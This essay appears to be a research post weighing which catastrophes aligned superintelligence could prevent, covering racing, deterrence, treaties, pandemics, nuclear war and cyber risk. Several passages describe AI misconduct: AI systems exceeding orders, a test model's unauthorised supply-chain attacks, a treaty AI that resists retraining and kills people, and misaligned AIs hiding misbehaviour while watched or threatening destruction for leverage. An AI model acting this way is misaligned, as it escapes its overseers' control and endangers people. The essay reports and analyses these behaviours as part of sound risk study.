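In a forum debate about AI that follows instructions, a sceptic replied that powerful people already have clever advisers but seldom ask them how to prevent catastrophes. Public agencies fund many of the world's best scientists and mostly ask them about other things. Governments also pay for research on dangerous viruses that could escape from a laboratory, and better technology wouldn't stop research that they want to continue. Even if an AI's owner did ask, they might reject the answer. If the AI proposed a worldwide persuasion campaign, the owner might remember films in which such plans end badly and choose something milder that probably wouldn't work.

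His opponent pointed out that the heads of AI companies want to live as much as anyone, and that researchers already study how to prevent nuclear war and pandemics. An owner who trusted the AI could ask more questions and then choose the plan with the better odds.

The sceptic's examples show that people neglect these dangers, but not that they would ignore a clear warning from an adviser far better than any they have had. An AI that understands what its owner wants may also warn them without being asked, since most owners would want to know if their laboratory was about to start a pandemic. The harder case is an owner who understands the danger and accepts it. A government may keep a risky weapon because it fears its rival more than an accident, and an intent-aligned AI would then help maintain the weapon.

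### Alignment comes in degrees

So far we have assumed that the owners' AIs obey perfectly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment can also be partial. This could be good if an AI is aligned enough not to seize power but not reliable enough to carry out its owner's plan to conquer the world. It could be bad if an AI obeys well enough to help with one catastrophic attack but is still likely to seize power itself.

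Alignment also differs between developers. Nielsen wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had been trained with some success to refuse dangerous requests, while DeepSeek's model appeared to have few or no safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

People can also change a model's behaviour after its release. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an openly available model give far more help with making pandemic agents.

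These examples concern models far short of superintelligence, and they involve refusing harmful requests, not loyalty to an owner. Even so, they make it hard to imagine all the world's AI becoming aligned on the same day. If several states own superintelligences, one of those AIs might be much less reliable than the rest. A mostly aligned AI that starts a war by exceeding its orders could be as dangerous to its owner's rivals as an AI whose owner wants the war.

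### One actor's dominance

Rivalry would end if somebody created a guardian system with authority over the whole world. One way is for a single actor to gain a large enough lead to impose its own. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

If AI that does AI research improves itself quickly, the leader might pull far ahead within months. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough to dominate rivals. If capability came in levels, an actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at two or three on a common five-level security scale, on which only level five would keep out a determined major state. Rapid self-improvement also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no human has the advantage.

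The lead might be small even within one country. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows one dominant American AI company. A follow-up, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives that company two strong competitors a month behind, a change meant to better reflect the situation at the start of 2026.

Even if the leader's AI works perfectly, other states may not trust a rival with complete power over them to use it only to keep the peace. Those that don't would have a strong reason to attack while they still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a secret American project to build superintelligence would be easy to see by satellite and easy to attack. Burying the data centres could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

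Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. These cases show that leaders and intellectuals take preventive war seriously when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon, but they don't show that such a war is likely. The incentive to attack first could be stronger with superintelligence, because a state that expects permanent defeat has less to lose by attacking.

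Supporters of racing to AGI usually reply that somebody will win and that it had better be them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a prisoner's dilemma between two states, then change two of the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both race because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and they lower the payoff from racing alone because winning may not bring dominance:

| What the states do | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Payoffs after both changes |
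|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. After the changes, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Since racing never leaves it worse off, the table alone doesn't justify restraint. The argument also depends on the claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this claim, partly by arguing that no real race to AGI had begun when they wrote.

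### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want no single winner. They propose a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

The rivals would start by spying. If they found a dangerous project, they could secretly corrupt its training, then launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power systems, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Under the proposal, states would keep such attacks from escalating into a wider war by agreeing in advance what each step means, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. AI inspectors could report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.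 States could also build a joint off-switch.

MAIM requires little goodwill, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing and must believe its threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that it works only if all the important actors already believe in it. They add that AI might make the leading projects much harder to disrupt with cyberattacks, though nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more. If defenders benefit more, bombing might be the only threat left, and a state could bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden project was inside. They still think deterrence might be worth using for a while, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war.

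If the aim is a guardian, the greater difficulty is that MAIM could only give people a limited time to negotiate one. It is meant to delay superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. It also becomes less effective as better algorithms and chips reduce the need for huge data centres. Once several states have aligned superintelligences, with copies in many places, disabling one would be much harder than disrupting its training.

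### A treaty with its own AI

Rivals could instead build the guardian together. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China design an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between them. It keeps enforcing the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it, so neither government can quietly turn it against the other.

In the scenario's race ending, the plan fails. The deal is really between the two countries' AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits their distorted values and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In a variant, the two AIs advise their governments to build Consensus-1, it takes both governments' aims into account, and the world flourishes. Stories can't show which outcome is more likely. The bad ending also depends on misaligned AI, so it is no argument against such a treaty after alignment has succeeded. But it shows why governments would want to check the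 AIs that designed their guardian as carefully as the guardian itself.

Even if both sides had aligned AI, each government would still worry that the other had secretly built loyalty to itself into the shared guardian system. Both could have their own AIs examine the system, but those AIs would have to be able to find a trick planned by a superintelligence. Once a trusted system was running, there would be little reason to strike first because the attack would fail. The dangerous time would be just before that, when a state that suspected a trick or was left out of the treaty might see its last chance to act.

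Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a slower course. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China that would ban runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence until 2040. People would spend the cautious decade working on alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Even so, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI under the deal, but slowly and safely. The plan therefore aims for a safer multipolar world without relying on one system to watch everybody.

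Any such deal needs inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspecting whole laboratories because each side would need to know what research the other was doing. It argues that China would have a strong incentive to agree if the situation became unstable enough and the United States slowed down at home and offered mutual audits. Hendrycks and colleagues are more doubtful about voluntary pauses because armies want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an AI treaty.

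The US and Chinese governments have little trust to build on. Before their September 2026 talks on AI, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw a possible chance to cooperate on loss of control but warned against expecting a treaty. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that officials in both countries worry about AI that its operators can't control, although the two countries' laws are often incompatible. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says China wants to build alternative international institutions for AI, while the United States prefers voluntary measures. A shared fear of rogue AI gives the two countries a reason to cooperate before alignment succeeds, but that fear might fade afterwards, when they would need to agree on a guardian.

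### Would governments let a guardian overrule them?

Fear of losing control of AI could also make governments reluctant to authorise a guardian they can't overrule. GCSP notes that this fear already appears in national threat assessments, although the science remains uncertain.

Taken literally, that rule would exclude Consensus-1, which would ignore later orders from both of its makers. It would also conflict with the guardian Neyman proposed, which would destroy an invading army's weapons without asking anyone. A defender could answer that humans would have made the decision in advance, when they signed the treaty. It is unclear whether that counts as human control, especially 50 years later, when nobody who signed the treaty is still in office.

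The guardian could instead wait for permission from a council of governments. This would keep humans in charge but protect people less. A long-range missile can reach its target in about half an hour, and the council might need longer than that to meet. The great powers would probably insist on a veto like the one the permanent members of the UN Security Council have, and they could use it when they were the aggressors.

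This rule is meant for rogue or badly supervised AI, but it would also limit an AI that worked perfectly. Governments might not insist on it, and a terrible war could change the minds of those that did, but we can't assume they will soon let aligned AI overrule them.

### Would one power be safer than several?

MacAskill makes what he calls a modest argument for a more unipolar world. If a single broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and much of the world's military power, fewer actors could start a global war or an arms race in biological weapons. The coalition could also coordinate defences against pandemics and retire dangerous, obsolete technologies.

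This argument is persuasive about a unipolar world that already exists, but the attempt to create one might cause the war it was meant to prevent. Suppose that rivalry carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic war each year, or about 18 per cent over 20 years. A bid for dominance that had a 10 per cent chance of causing such a war, and otherwise succeeded at once, would then look safer. But if a treaty could end the rivalry after five years, waiting would carry a risk of only about 5 per cent, and the bid would be more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the answer depends on how long rivalry would otherwise last as well as on how dangerous it is.

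A single power might also abuse its position. MacAskill himself calls a malevolent or incompetent one "terrifying". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power. When there are several powers, a cruel or foolish one faces resistance, and its people can escape to another country or at least see that life is better there. Without these checks, a single power's mistakes could last a very long time.

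The case for unipolarity is therefore much stronger for a coalition that other states join willingly than for a country that defeats them. Such a coalition gives nobody a reason to strike first, and its members can restrain one another. But it needs trust that rivals lack, and the more power its members keep to restrain one another, the more easily it could break up into rivals again.

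## Which catastrophes could still happen?

MacAskill's draft lists four kinds of disaster that could set civilisation back after AGI: an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a failed attempt by AIs to take over, and a slow decline in which people ban advanced AI while birth rates keep falling. Commenters replied that superintelligence would almost certainly solve climate change but was less certain to solve nuclear war, and that robots would survive any pandemic. Nobody in that discussion worked out in detail how to remove each danger. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on disease, war and computer security, whose authors seldom had superintelligence in mind.

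A danger could remain after superintelligence is aligned because nobody knows how to stop it, because the defences haven't been built yet, or because governments won't agree to them. Superintelligence would help most with the first of these problems.

### Engineered pandemics

MacAskill thinks that even the worst engineered pandemic would probably kill vast numbers of people and cause social collapse, but not extinction, because a pathogen could hardly reach every submarine crew, Antarctic researcher and remote islander. If he is right, most of the danger from such pandemics comes from catastrophes short of extinction, which the all-or-nothing assumption leaves out.

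AI will probably increase this danger before reducing it. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI's help to attackers may improve as fast as computing does, while the physical equipment that protects people can't improve that quickly. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that the AI company Anthropic has already disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show whether the answers would have let anyone build a weapon.

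Vaccines alone would come too late. The vaccine funder CEPI wants to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat (Ghani, *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*). If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one case would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because people stay at home and the virus runs out of people to infect, but much of the harm would still happen before a vaccine was ready. Vaccinating people also takes time. After the first covid-19 vaccinations, it took most of a year for half of the world's population to get a dose.

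Masks and clean air would slow the spread of infection, which would give people more time to respond. If they stretched the doubling time from three days to ten, infections would grow only about a thousandfold in 100 days. They also work against any airborne pathogen, including one that an attacker designed to defeat existing medicines. Soviet weapons scientists tried to do this by developing a plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

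A June 2024 report from the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, found that manufacturers could not produce enough high-quality respirators for future pandemics. It focused on reusable respirators and stockpiles. If a fifth of the world's people had jobs that couldn't stop during a pandemic, buying each of them a $20 reusable respirator would cost about $32 billion. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that governments could solve much of this problem within a year or two, without superintelligence, if they wanted to.

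Cleaning the air in buildings would take longer. The germ-killing lamps mentioned earlier use far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light. In one experiment described in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, the lamps cleared a room of bacteria as effectively as 184 complete air changes an hour. American health authorities recommend at least five an hour in workplaces, and operating rooms need 20. The article's author works for Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes the technology, but independent research is also encouraging. Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, calculated that the lamps would be highly cost-effective in Switzerland and Germany, even in an ordinary winter, though they called for tests in real buildings.

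Cost and regulation are both obstacles to the use of far-UVC lamps. A specialist in an online discussion thought that the current type could never cost much less than a third of its present price. Lamps based on solid-state chips might eventually cost a twentieth as much, but he expected factory production to take roughly five to ten years and up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) lists uncertain rules and a lack of standard safety guidelines among the reasons hospitals have been slow to install far-UVC. A superintelligence might design the cheaper lamp in days, but that would not remove the delays in manufacturing and adoption.

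All these defences work better if people notice the outbreak early. If infections double every three days, noticing it a week sooner means about a fifth as many infections. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses covid-19 as a stress test to diagnose failures in existing monitoring, and discusses how to build systems that run all the time. AI could read genetic data from sewage and airports very quickly, but laboratories have to collect the samples first, and governments have to share the results.

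A reasonable guess is that a determined world with aligned superintelligence could store enough respirators and set up good monitoring in one to three years, and protect most crowded buildings in five to ten. Nobody has published a careful estimate for a world like that. The danger would fall a lot before the work was finished, because each of these defenses slows an outbreak and gives the others more time.

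Some governments might not want everyone to be protected. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while it expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of scientists for two decades. Scharfman and Strahle note that the Soviet Union also stored vaccines for its own population. The treaty has no means of enforcement, and its support unit has four staff. A government with an intent-aligned superintelligence could carry out the Soviet plan more competently, protecting its own citizens while keeping the weapon.

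### What robots would change

One commenter thought that MacAskill's illustrative figure of 10 per cent for a setback caused by disease was too high, because AI systems and robots don't catch diseases. They need energy and mines but not farms, and a few systems could hold the practical knowledge of almost every trade. If so, a pandemic could destroy industrial civilisation only by striking before robots could keep it going.

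The best argument in the discussion for expecting collapse to become much less likely is that robots could do essential work when people can't. This applies well before robots can replace everyone. A pandemic brings down a power grid when its engineers are dead or too frightened to come to work. Even a modest number of robots could keep power stations and water plants running while people stayed at home, which would save lives as well as machinery.

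Robots would need to be numerous and self-sufficient, though. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers might, at best, make 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. That could be plenty to run essential services, but it is probably too few to maintain the whole chain of mines, chemical plants and chip factories that makes new robots. Without spare parts, a robot stops working after some years. The protection depends on whether machines can repair and replace one another without human help. Until they can, fewer people have to survive than without robots, but some still do.

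Robots also offer little protection from dangers that destroy machines. A nuclear war would hit factories and power stations, and smoke that dimmed the sun enough to ruin harvests would also cut the output of solar panels. If most robots ran the same software, a single flaw could let an attacker stop them all. Someone would also need the authority to instruct them. If an intent-aligned AI took orders from a hundred officials and all of them died, the survivors could have a working robot industry but no agreed way to direct it, unless the AI's makers had planned for this.

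### Nuclear war

Governments already know how to remove the danger of nuclear war by dismantling their roughly 12,000 warheads, but they keep them because they don't trust one another. A commenter on MacAskill's draft doubted that superintelligence would solve this problem, since the world might still be divided among hostile powers.

A superintelligence could try to shoot the missiles down instead. If one side launched 1,500 warheads and the defence stopped 99 per cent, 15 would still land, enough to destroy several of the largest cities in any country. A better defence might be possible, but a state with a nearly perfect one could attack others without fear of retaliation. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to strike, or to build many more weapons, before the defence was ready. MacAskill worries that an arms race driven by AI could greatly enlarge the world's arsenals before a war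 begins.

Hunger might cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot too high for rain to wash out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, modeled how six amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that, if countries stopped trading food, a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people and a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion. The attacks in the war between the United States and Russia would directly kill about 360 million people.

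Other researchers dispute how much soot would get that high. In a 2018 paper, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate hardly changed. Robock and others replied that the simulated district had far less to burn than a dense Indian or Pakistani city. Researchers at Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and a 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every step from the fires to the famine.

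Both sides of this dispute have concentrated on the smaller war, so the Los Alamos result doesn't show that a war between the United States and Russia would be harmless to the climate. But even the higher estimates for present arsenals, of more than 5 billion deaths, amount to about two-thirds of the world's population, while the war in MacAskill's scenario kills at least 90 per cent. Killing that many would take larger arsenals, or a breakdown of society that kills many of those who survived the hunger. It is easier to imagine a war that leaves billions alive but destroys nearly all the world's advanced chip factories, which are concentrated in a few places.

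Superintelligence could do more about the famine than about the war. A person can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so feeding eight billion people for a year would take around 1.75 billion tonnes, roughly three-fifths of the world's annual cereal harvest. Farmers could fill such a reserve in ten years by growing 6 per cent more than people ate, and factories that make food without sunlight could add to it. Neither measure would require any government to give up nuclear weapons. If Xia and colleagues are right about the soot, these measures could prevent most of the deaths from a nuclear war.

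### Attacks on critical infrastructure

AI became much better at breaking into computer networks in 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers followed many standard security practices and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time as 15.4 hours and the median cost as $168. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

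No defenders were active during the test, so it doesn't show whether the model would have escaped notice on a network with a security team. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave it more access at the start than the testers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The network also imitated an office's, not the controls of a power station. But the institute describes the result as a minimum, since a model that passes a test may be able to do much more.

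Skills like these soon reach people outside the leading companies. According to the AI Security Institute, models that anyone can download lagged six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking in 2025, and the gap has narrowed since. The institute warns that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed organisations that had bought "tech on the cheap" and left old weaknesses in place. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

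Superintelligence could probably give defenders the advantage over hackers. An attacker needs only one flaw, which helps attackers as long as flaws are plentiful. But a program has a finite number of flaws, and a superintelligence with the best hacking skills could find nearly all of them before anyone else did, then rewrite the program or prove mathematically that certain attacks can't work. Anyone can easily copy a repaired program, so in this case most of the problem is not knowing what the flaws are or how to fix them.

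Old equipment and the cost of replacing it could leave some infrastructure vulnerable. Many industrial machines run for decades on controllers that weren't designed to receive updates, so engineers would have to replace them by hand. Some owners won't pay for this until the law requires it. A state might also refuse, with good reason, to let a foreign AI examine its power grid, because an AI that can find all the flaws can exploit them.

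A blackout across a continent for months would threaten civilisation, because water, food and medicine all depend on electricity. A power cut of a few days wouldn't, and people can undo the damage from most cyberattacks. As AI and robots take over more work, people will be less able to manage without them. Robots that protect civilisation from a pandemic therefore also make it more vulnerable to an attack on their software or power supply.

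### A failed AI takeover

In MacAskill's scenario, a coalition of AIs tries to seize control. Humans and aligned AIs defeat it, but the fighting destroys most of the power grid or sets off a nuclear exchange. Much of this danger comes before superintelligence is aligned. Some would remain afterwards if another developer released a badly trained AI, or if misaligned copies made before then were still hidden.

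The warning signs so far are small. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This was misbehaviour in a test, not an attempt to take control, but it shows that a very capable system can still do things its operators never approved.

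Aligned superintelligence could remove the danger from a misaligned system only by recognising it, even if it behaves well while watched, and stopping it before it gained much power. If people have solved alignment, they probably also know a good deal about recognising failures, so recognition may not be the obstacle for long. Getting access would be harder, because the AIs most in need of inspection may be in another country's military data centres, and that country would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

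A rebellion against aligned superintelligences would also be unlikely to succeed, because the aligned systems would start with more computers, more factories and human support. A clever AI would see this and might not rebel. It might instead threaten destruction to gain concessions, which would work only if others believed the threat. The danger would be greatest early on, when the aligned AIs have only a small lead and have not yet protected the weapons and networks that a rebel could use.

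### Rejection and population decline

In a scenario MacAskill calls speculative, civilization collapses slowly after a successful transition. The transition frightens people so badly that they ban advanced AI, and birth rates fall. By 2400, a few hundred million people might be living with simple technology.

The dates are at least arithmetically possible. If women everywhere averaged 1.4 children, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before. A population of 10 billion would then shrink to 300 million in just under nine generations, or about 260 years.

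A commenter objected that groups with many children would gradually replace the others. Suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to communities that grow by half each generation, which takes about three children per woman, while everyone else shrinks by a third. If the children stay in their communities, the two groups become equal in size after about six generations. Total population would fall to about a fifth of its starting level, or 2 billion, and then rise. The objection gives strong reason to doubt a lasting loss of people, but weaker reason to doubt a loss of technology. The communities with the largest families today are often religious and wary of modern technology, and if they become the majority, they may not want chip factories. The objection also depends heavily on whether their children stay, and many people have left such communities before.

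Superintelligence could easily make up for a shortage of workers, but in this scenario people have forbidden it from doing so. An intent-aligned AI would obey the ban, and a value-aligned one might too if it thought people had the right to decide. Either could argue against the ban beforehand, but superhuman persuasion might be one of the things people fear. The obstacle is entirely political, and more capable AI would probably make people more afraid.

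The ban would have to be worldwide and last for centuries. A single country that kept its robots could grow far richer and stronger than the rest within a few decades, and others would feel pressure to follow. That makes the full scenario unlikely. Partial rejection is more likely, and it matters mainly because it would delay every defence that depends on AI.

### Climate change and natural disasters

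A commenter on MacAskill's draft thought climate change would almost certainly be solved after superintelligence, so any collapse it caused would come before then. This seems right, because the task is mostly construction and needs little new knowledge. Current policies already point to a medium-low path for emissions rather than the worst case researchers once feared. Superintelligence would speed up the switch to clean energy, after which carbon dioxide could be removed from the air.

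Returning atmospheric carbon dioxide to its late-1980s level would mean removing at least 600 billion tonnes. At 2 megawatt-hours per tonne, roughly what present machines need, this would take about as much energy as the world now uses in seven years. Today's economy couldn't supply that much, but one that had doubled in size several times could.

Rapid economic growth could warm the planet through waste heat. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. After six doublings of energy use, this heat would warm the planet about two-thirds as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide does. If energy use doubled every year along with the economy, this would take six years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than fusion or nuclear power, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Industry could also move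 into space. A superintelligence would certainly notice the problem, but it is less certain that competing states would accept limits on their growth.

Natural disasters are the only dangers on the list that AI doesn't make worse, and they are also rare. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a one in 1,000 chance of wiping them out in each century, humans would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is probably lower. Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes together at about one in 10,000 per century.

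This reasoning barely applies to disasters that people survive. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people, and a new natural pandemic could kill as many, though the defences against engineered viruses would stop it too. Volcanoes are harder to deal with. The eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815 caused crop failures as far away as Europe and North America. In 2022 the volcano researchers Cassidy and Mani put the chance of an eruption that large at about one in six per century, which comes to about 5 per cent over 30 years. Nobody knows how to prevent such an eruption, and a superintelligence might not find a way, but food reserves would help afterwards, as they would after a nuclear war.

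Asteroid impacts are easier to prevent. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. Astronomers have already found most of the asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation, and better telescopes and larger spacecraft would deal with nearly all the rest.

### Would other planets help?

Settlements on other planets could protect civilisation if they could survive without Earth. One of MacAskill's commenters expected the risk of collapse to fall dramatically once people had founded civilisations that could not affect one another. If three such civilisations each had an independent 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a century, the chance of all three collapsing in that century would be one in 1,000.

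Settlements within the solar system wouldn't face independent risks. Mars would be a fair refuge from famine or an eruption, and a good one from a virus, because the journey takes more than half a year and sick passengers would show symptoms on the way. But hostile software could reach Mars by radio in 3 to 22 minutes, and a state that fought a war on Earth could send missiles to its enemy's colony. Settlements around different stars would be much safer, because even at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star.

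Another commenter agreed that settlement would help but expected it to take a long time after AGI, especially if people couldn't copy their minds into computers. A reply supported this by estimating that civilisation could double its energy use about 40 times before it needed to leave the solar system, which could take decades. However, this doesn't show how soon people could first send a ship.

A colony gives little protection until it can make everything it needs, including chips and medicines. If robots landed on Mars with 1,000 tonnes of machinery and doubled it every year, they would have about a million tonnes after ten years. No one knows whether that would be enough for a complete industry. Travelling to Mars, setting up the first machinery and keeping thousands of people alive would add years, so 20 to 50 years after superintelligence seems a reasonable range for a human settlement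 that could outlive Earth's civilisation. By then the defences on Earth should be in place, unless politics has blocked them.

A store of machines on the Moon, three days away, could be ready much sooner. Robots could guard copies of an aligned superintelligence there, along with enough equipment to help survivors rebuild, and they wouldn't need air, farms or a town. The store wouldn't prevent a catastrophe, but it might prevent the loss of the aligned AI. A bunker on Earth could provide much of the same protection for far less money.

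### How far and how soon

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments of MacAskill, his commenters and the researchers cited for each danger, not the output of a model. Times are counted from when superintelligence is aligned, on the assumption that most major governments accept its help but still don't trust one another.

| Danger | How far aligned superintelligence would reduce it | How soon | Main obstacle | Could AI make it worse first? |
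|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | A great deal | Partly in 1–3 years, mostly in 5–10 | Construction, then politics | Yes, probably more than any other danger here |
| Nuclear war | Famine a great deal, the war itself perhaps only a little | About 10 years for famine, no clear date for war | Politics | Yes, through an arms race |
| Attacks on infrastructure | A great deal | Months for software, 5–10 years for old equipment | Construction and money | Yes, and it has begun to |
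| Failed AI takeover | A great deal where inspectors have access, less elsewhere | 1–10 years | Politics, with some missing knowledge | Yes |
| Rejection of AI and population decline | Little, since a ban would remove the help | No clear date | Politics | Yes, by frightening people |
| Climate change | Almost completely | 10–30 years | Construction | Somewhat, through rapid growth |
| Natural disasters | Asteroids almost completely, the harm from eruptions a great deal | 5–20 years | Construction | Hardly at all |

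## How much existential risk would a later collapse add?

Some dangers that could remain after alignment might cause industrial civilisation to collapse without killing everyone. If no aligned AI survived, people would eventually have to go through the transition again. MacAskill's draft includes a short calculation of this risk.

### Facing the danger twice

A run is one passage through the time of perils. Let *p* be the chance that a run ends in existential catastrophe, and *q* the chance that a civilisation that survives its first run later suffers a catastrophic setback. MacAskill starts by assuming that there is at most one setback and that the second run is exactly as dangerous as the first.

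Existential catastrophe can then happen in two ways. Either the first run fails, with probability *p*, or people survive it (1 − *p*), suffer a setback (*q*) and fail the second time (*p*). The total probability is *p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*, where the second term is the Sisyphus risk.

MacAskill sets *p* at about one in six, or 17 per cent, which is Ord's estimate of all existential risk over the next century. If *q* is 10 per cent, the Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points. Total risk rises from 17 to 18.4 per cent, an increase of about a twelfth.

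The effect can be much larger for a single danger. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent over the century. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, and the second run carries a 10 per cent risk, the indirect route adds 0.5 percentage points, five times the direct risk. For engineered pandemics, a 10 per cent chance of a setback would add 1 point to Ord's direct estimate of 3.3 per cent. The model therefore raises the importance of nuclear war proportionally much more than that of pandemics.

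These inputs are only illustrations. MacAskill wrote the draft quickly with AI and doesn't derive the 5 or the 10 per cent. He also uses a rerun risk of 17 per cent in one example and 10 per cent in the next. The formula follows from its assumptions, so the useful disagreements are about the assumptions and the numbers.

The second run could easily be more or less dangerous than the first. If its risk is *p*₂, the Sisyphus risk becomes (1 − *p*)*qp*₂. Survivors might have worse governments and poorer mines, or inherit dangerous technologies without the habits that kept them safe. They might also be more careful because they remember the collapse. MacAskill doubts that such memories help much, since he doesn't think the 1918 influenza prepared anyone for covid-19. A commenter replied that earlier pandemics had improved the world's response to covid-19, and gave the speed of the vaccines as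 an example.

MacAskill thinks present society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If he is right, a society that rebuilt after a collapse would probably do worse, because most societies would. If the risk is 5 per cent in the first run and 20 per cent in the second, and the chance of a setback is 10 per cent, the Sisyphus risk is 1.9 percentage points, nearly two-fifths of the first-run risk.

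### More than one collapse

The second run could also end in a setback, and so could the third. Let *E* be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. A civilisation that collapses after surviving a run is back where it began, so it faces *E* again:

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 17 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, *E* is about 18.5 per cent, hardly more than with a single setback. If *q* is 50 per cent, *E* rises to 29 per cent, and the expected number of runs is about 1.7. As *q* approaches 100 per cent, so does *E*, because a civilisation that keeps collapsing will eventually fail a run.

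The formula also shows when preventing setbacks lowers *E* more than making each run safer. For small changes, a one-point cut in *q* lowers *E* by *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) times as much as a one-point cut in *p*, so cutting *q* does more only when *p*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *q*. The largest possible value of *p*(1 − *p*) is a quarter, when *p* is 50 per cent, and even then *q* would have to exceed 75 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, *q* would have to exceed 91 per cent.

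MacAskill makes a more modest claim about the value of reducing *q*. Once *p* is above about 11 per cent, cutting *q* by one percentage point is always worth at least as much as cutting *p* by a tenth of a point. With his main figures, it is worth about as much as cutting *p* by a sixth of a point.

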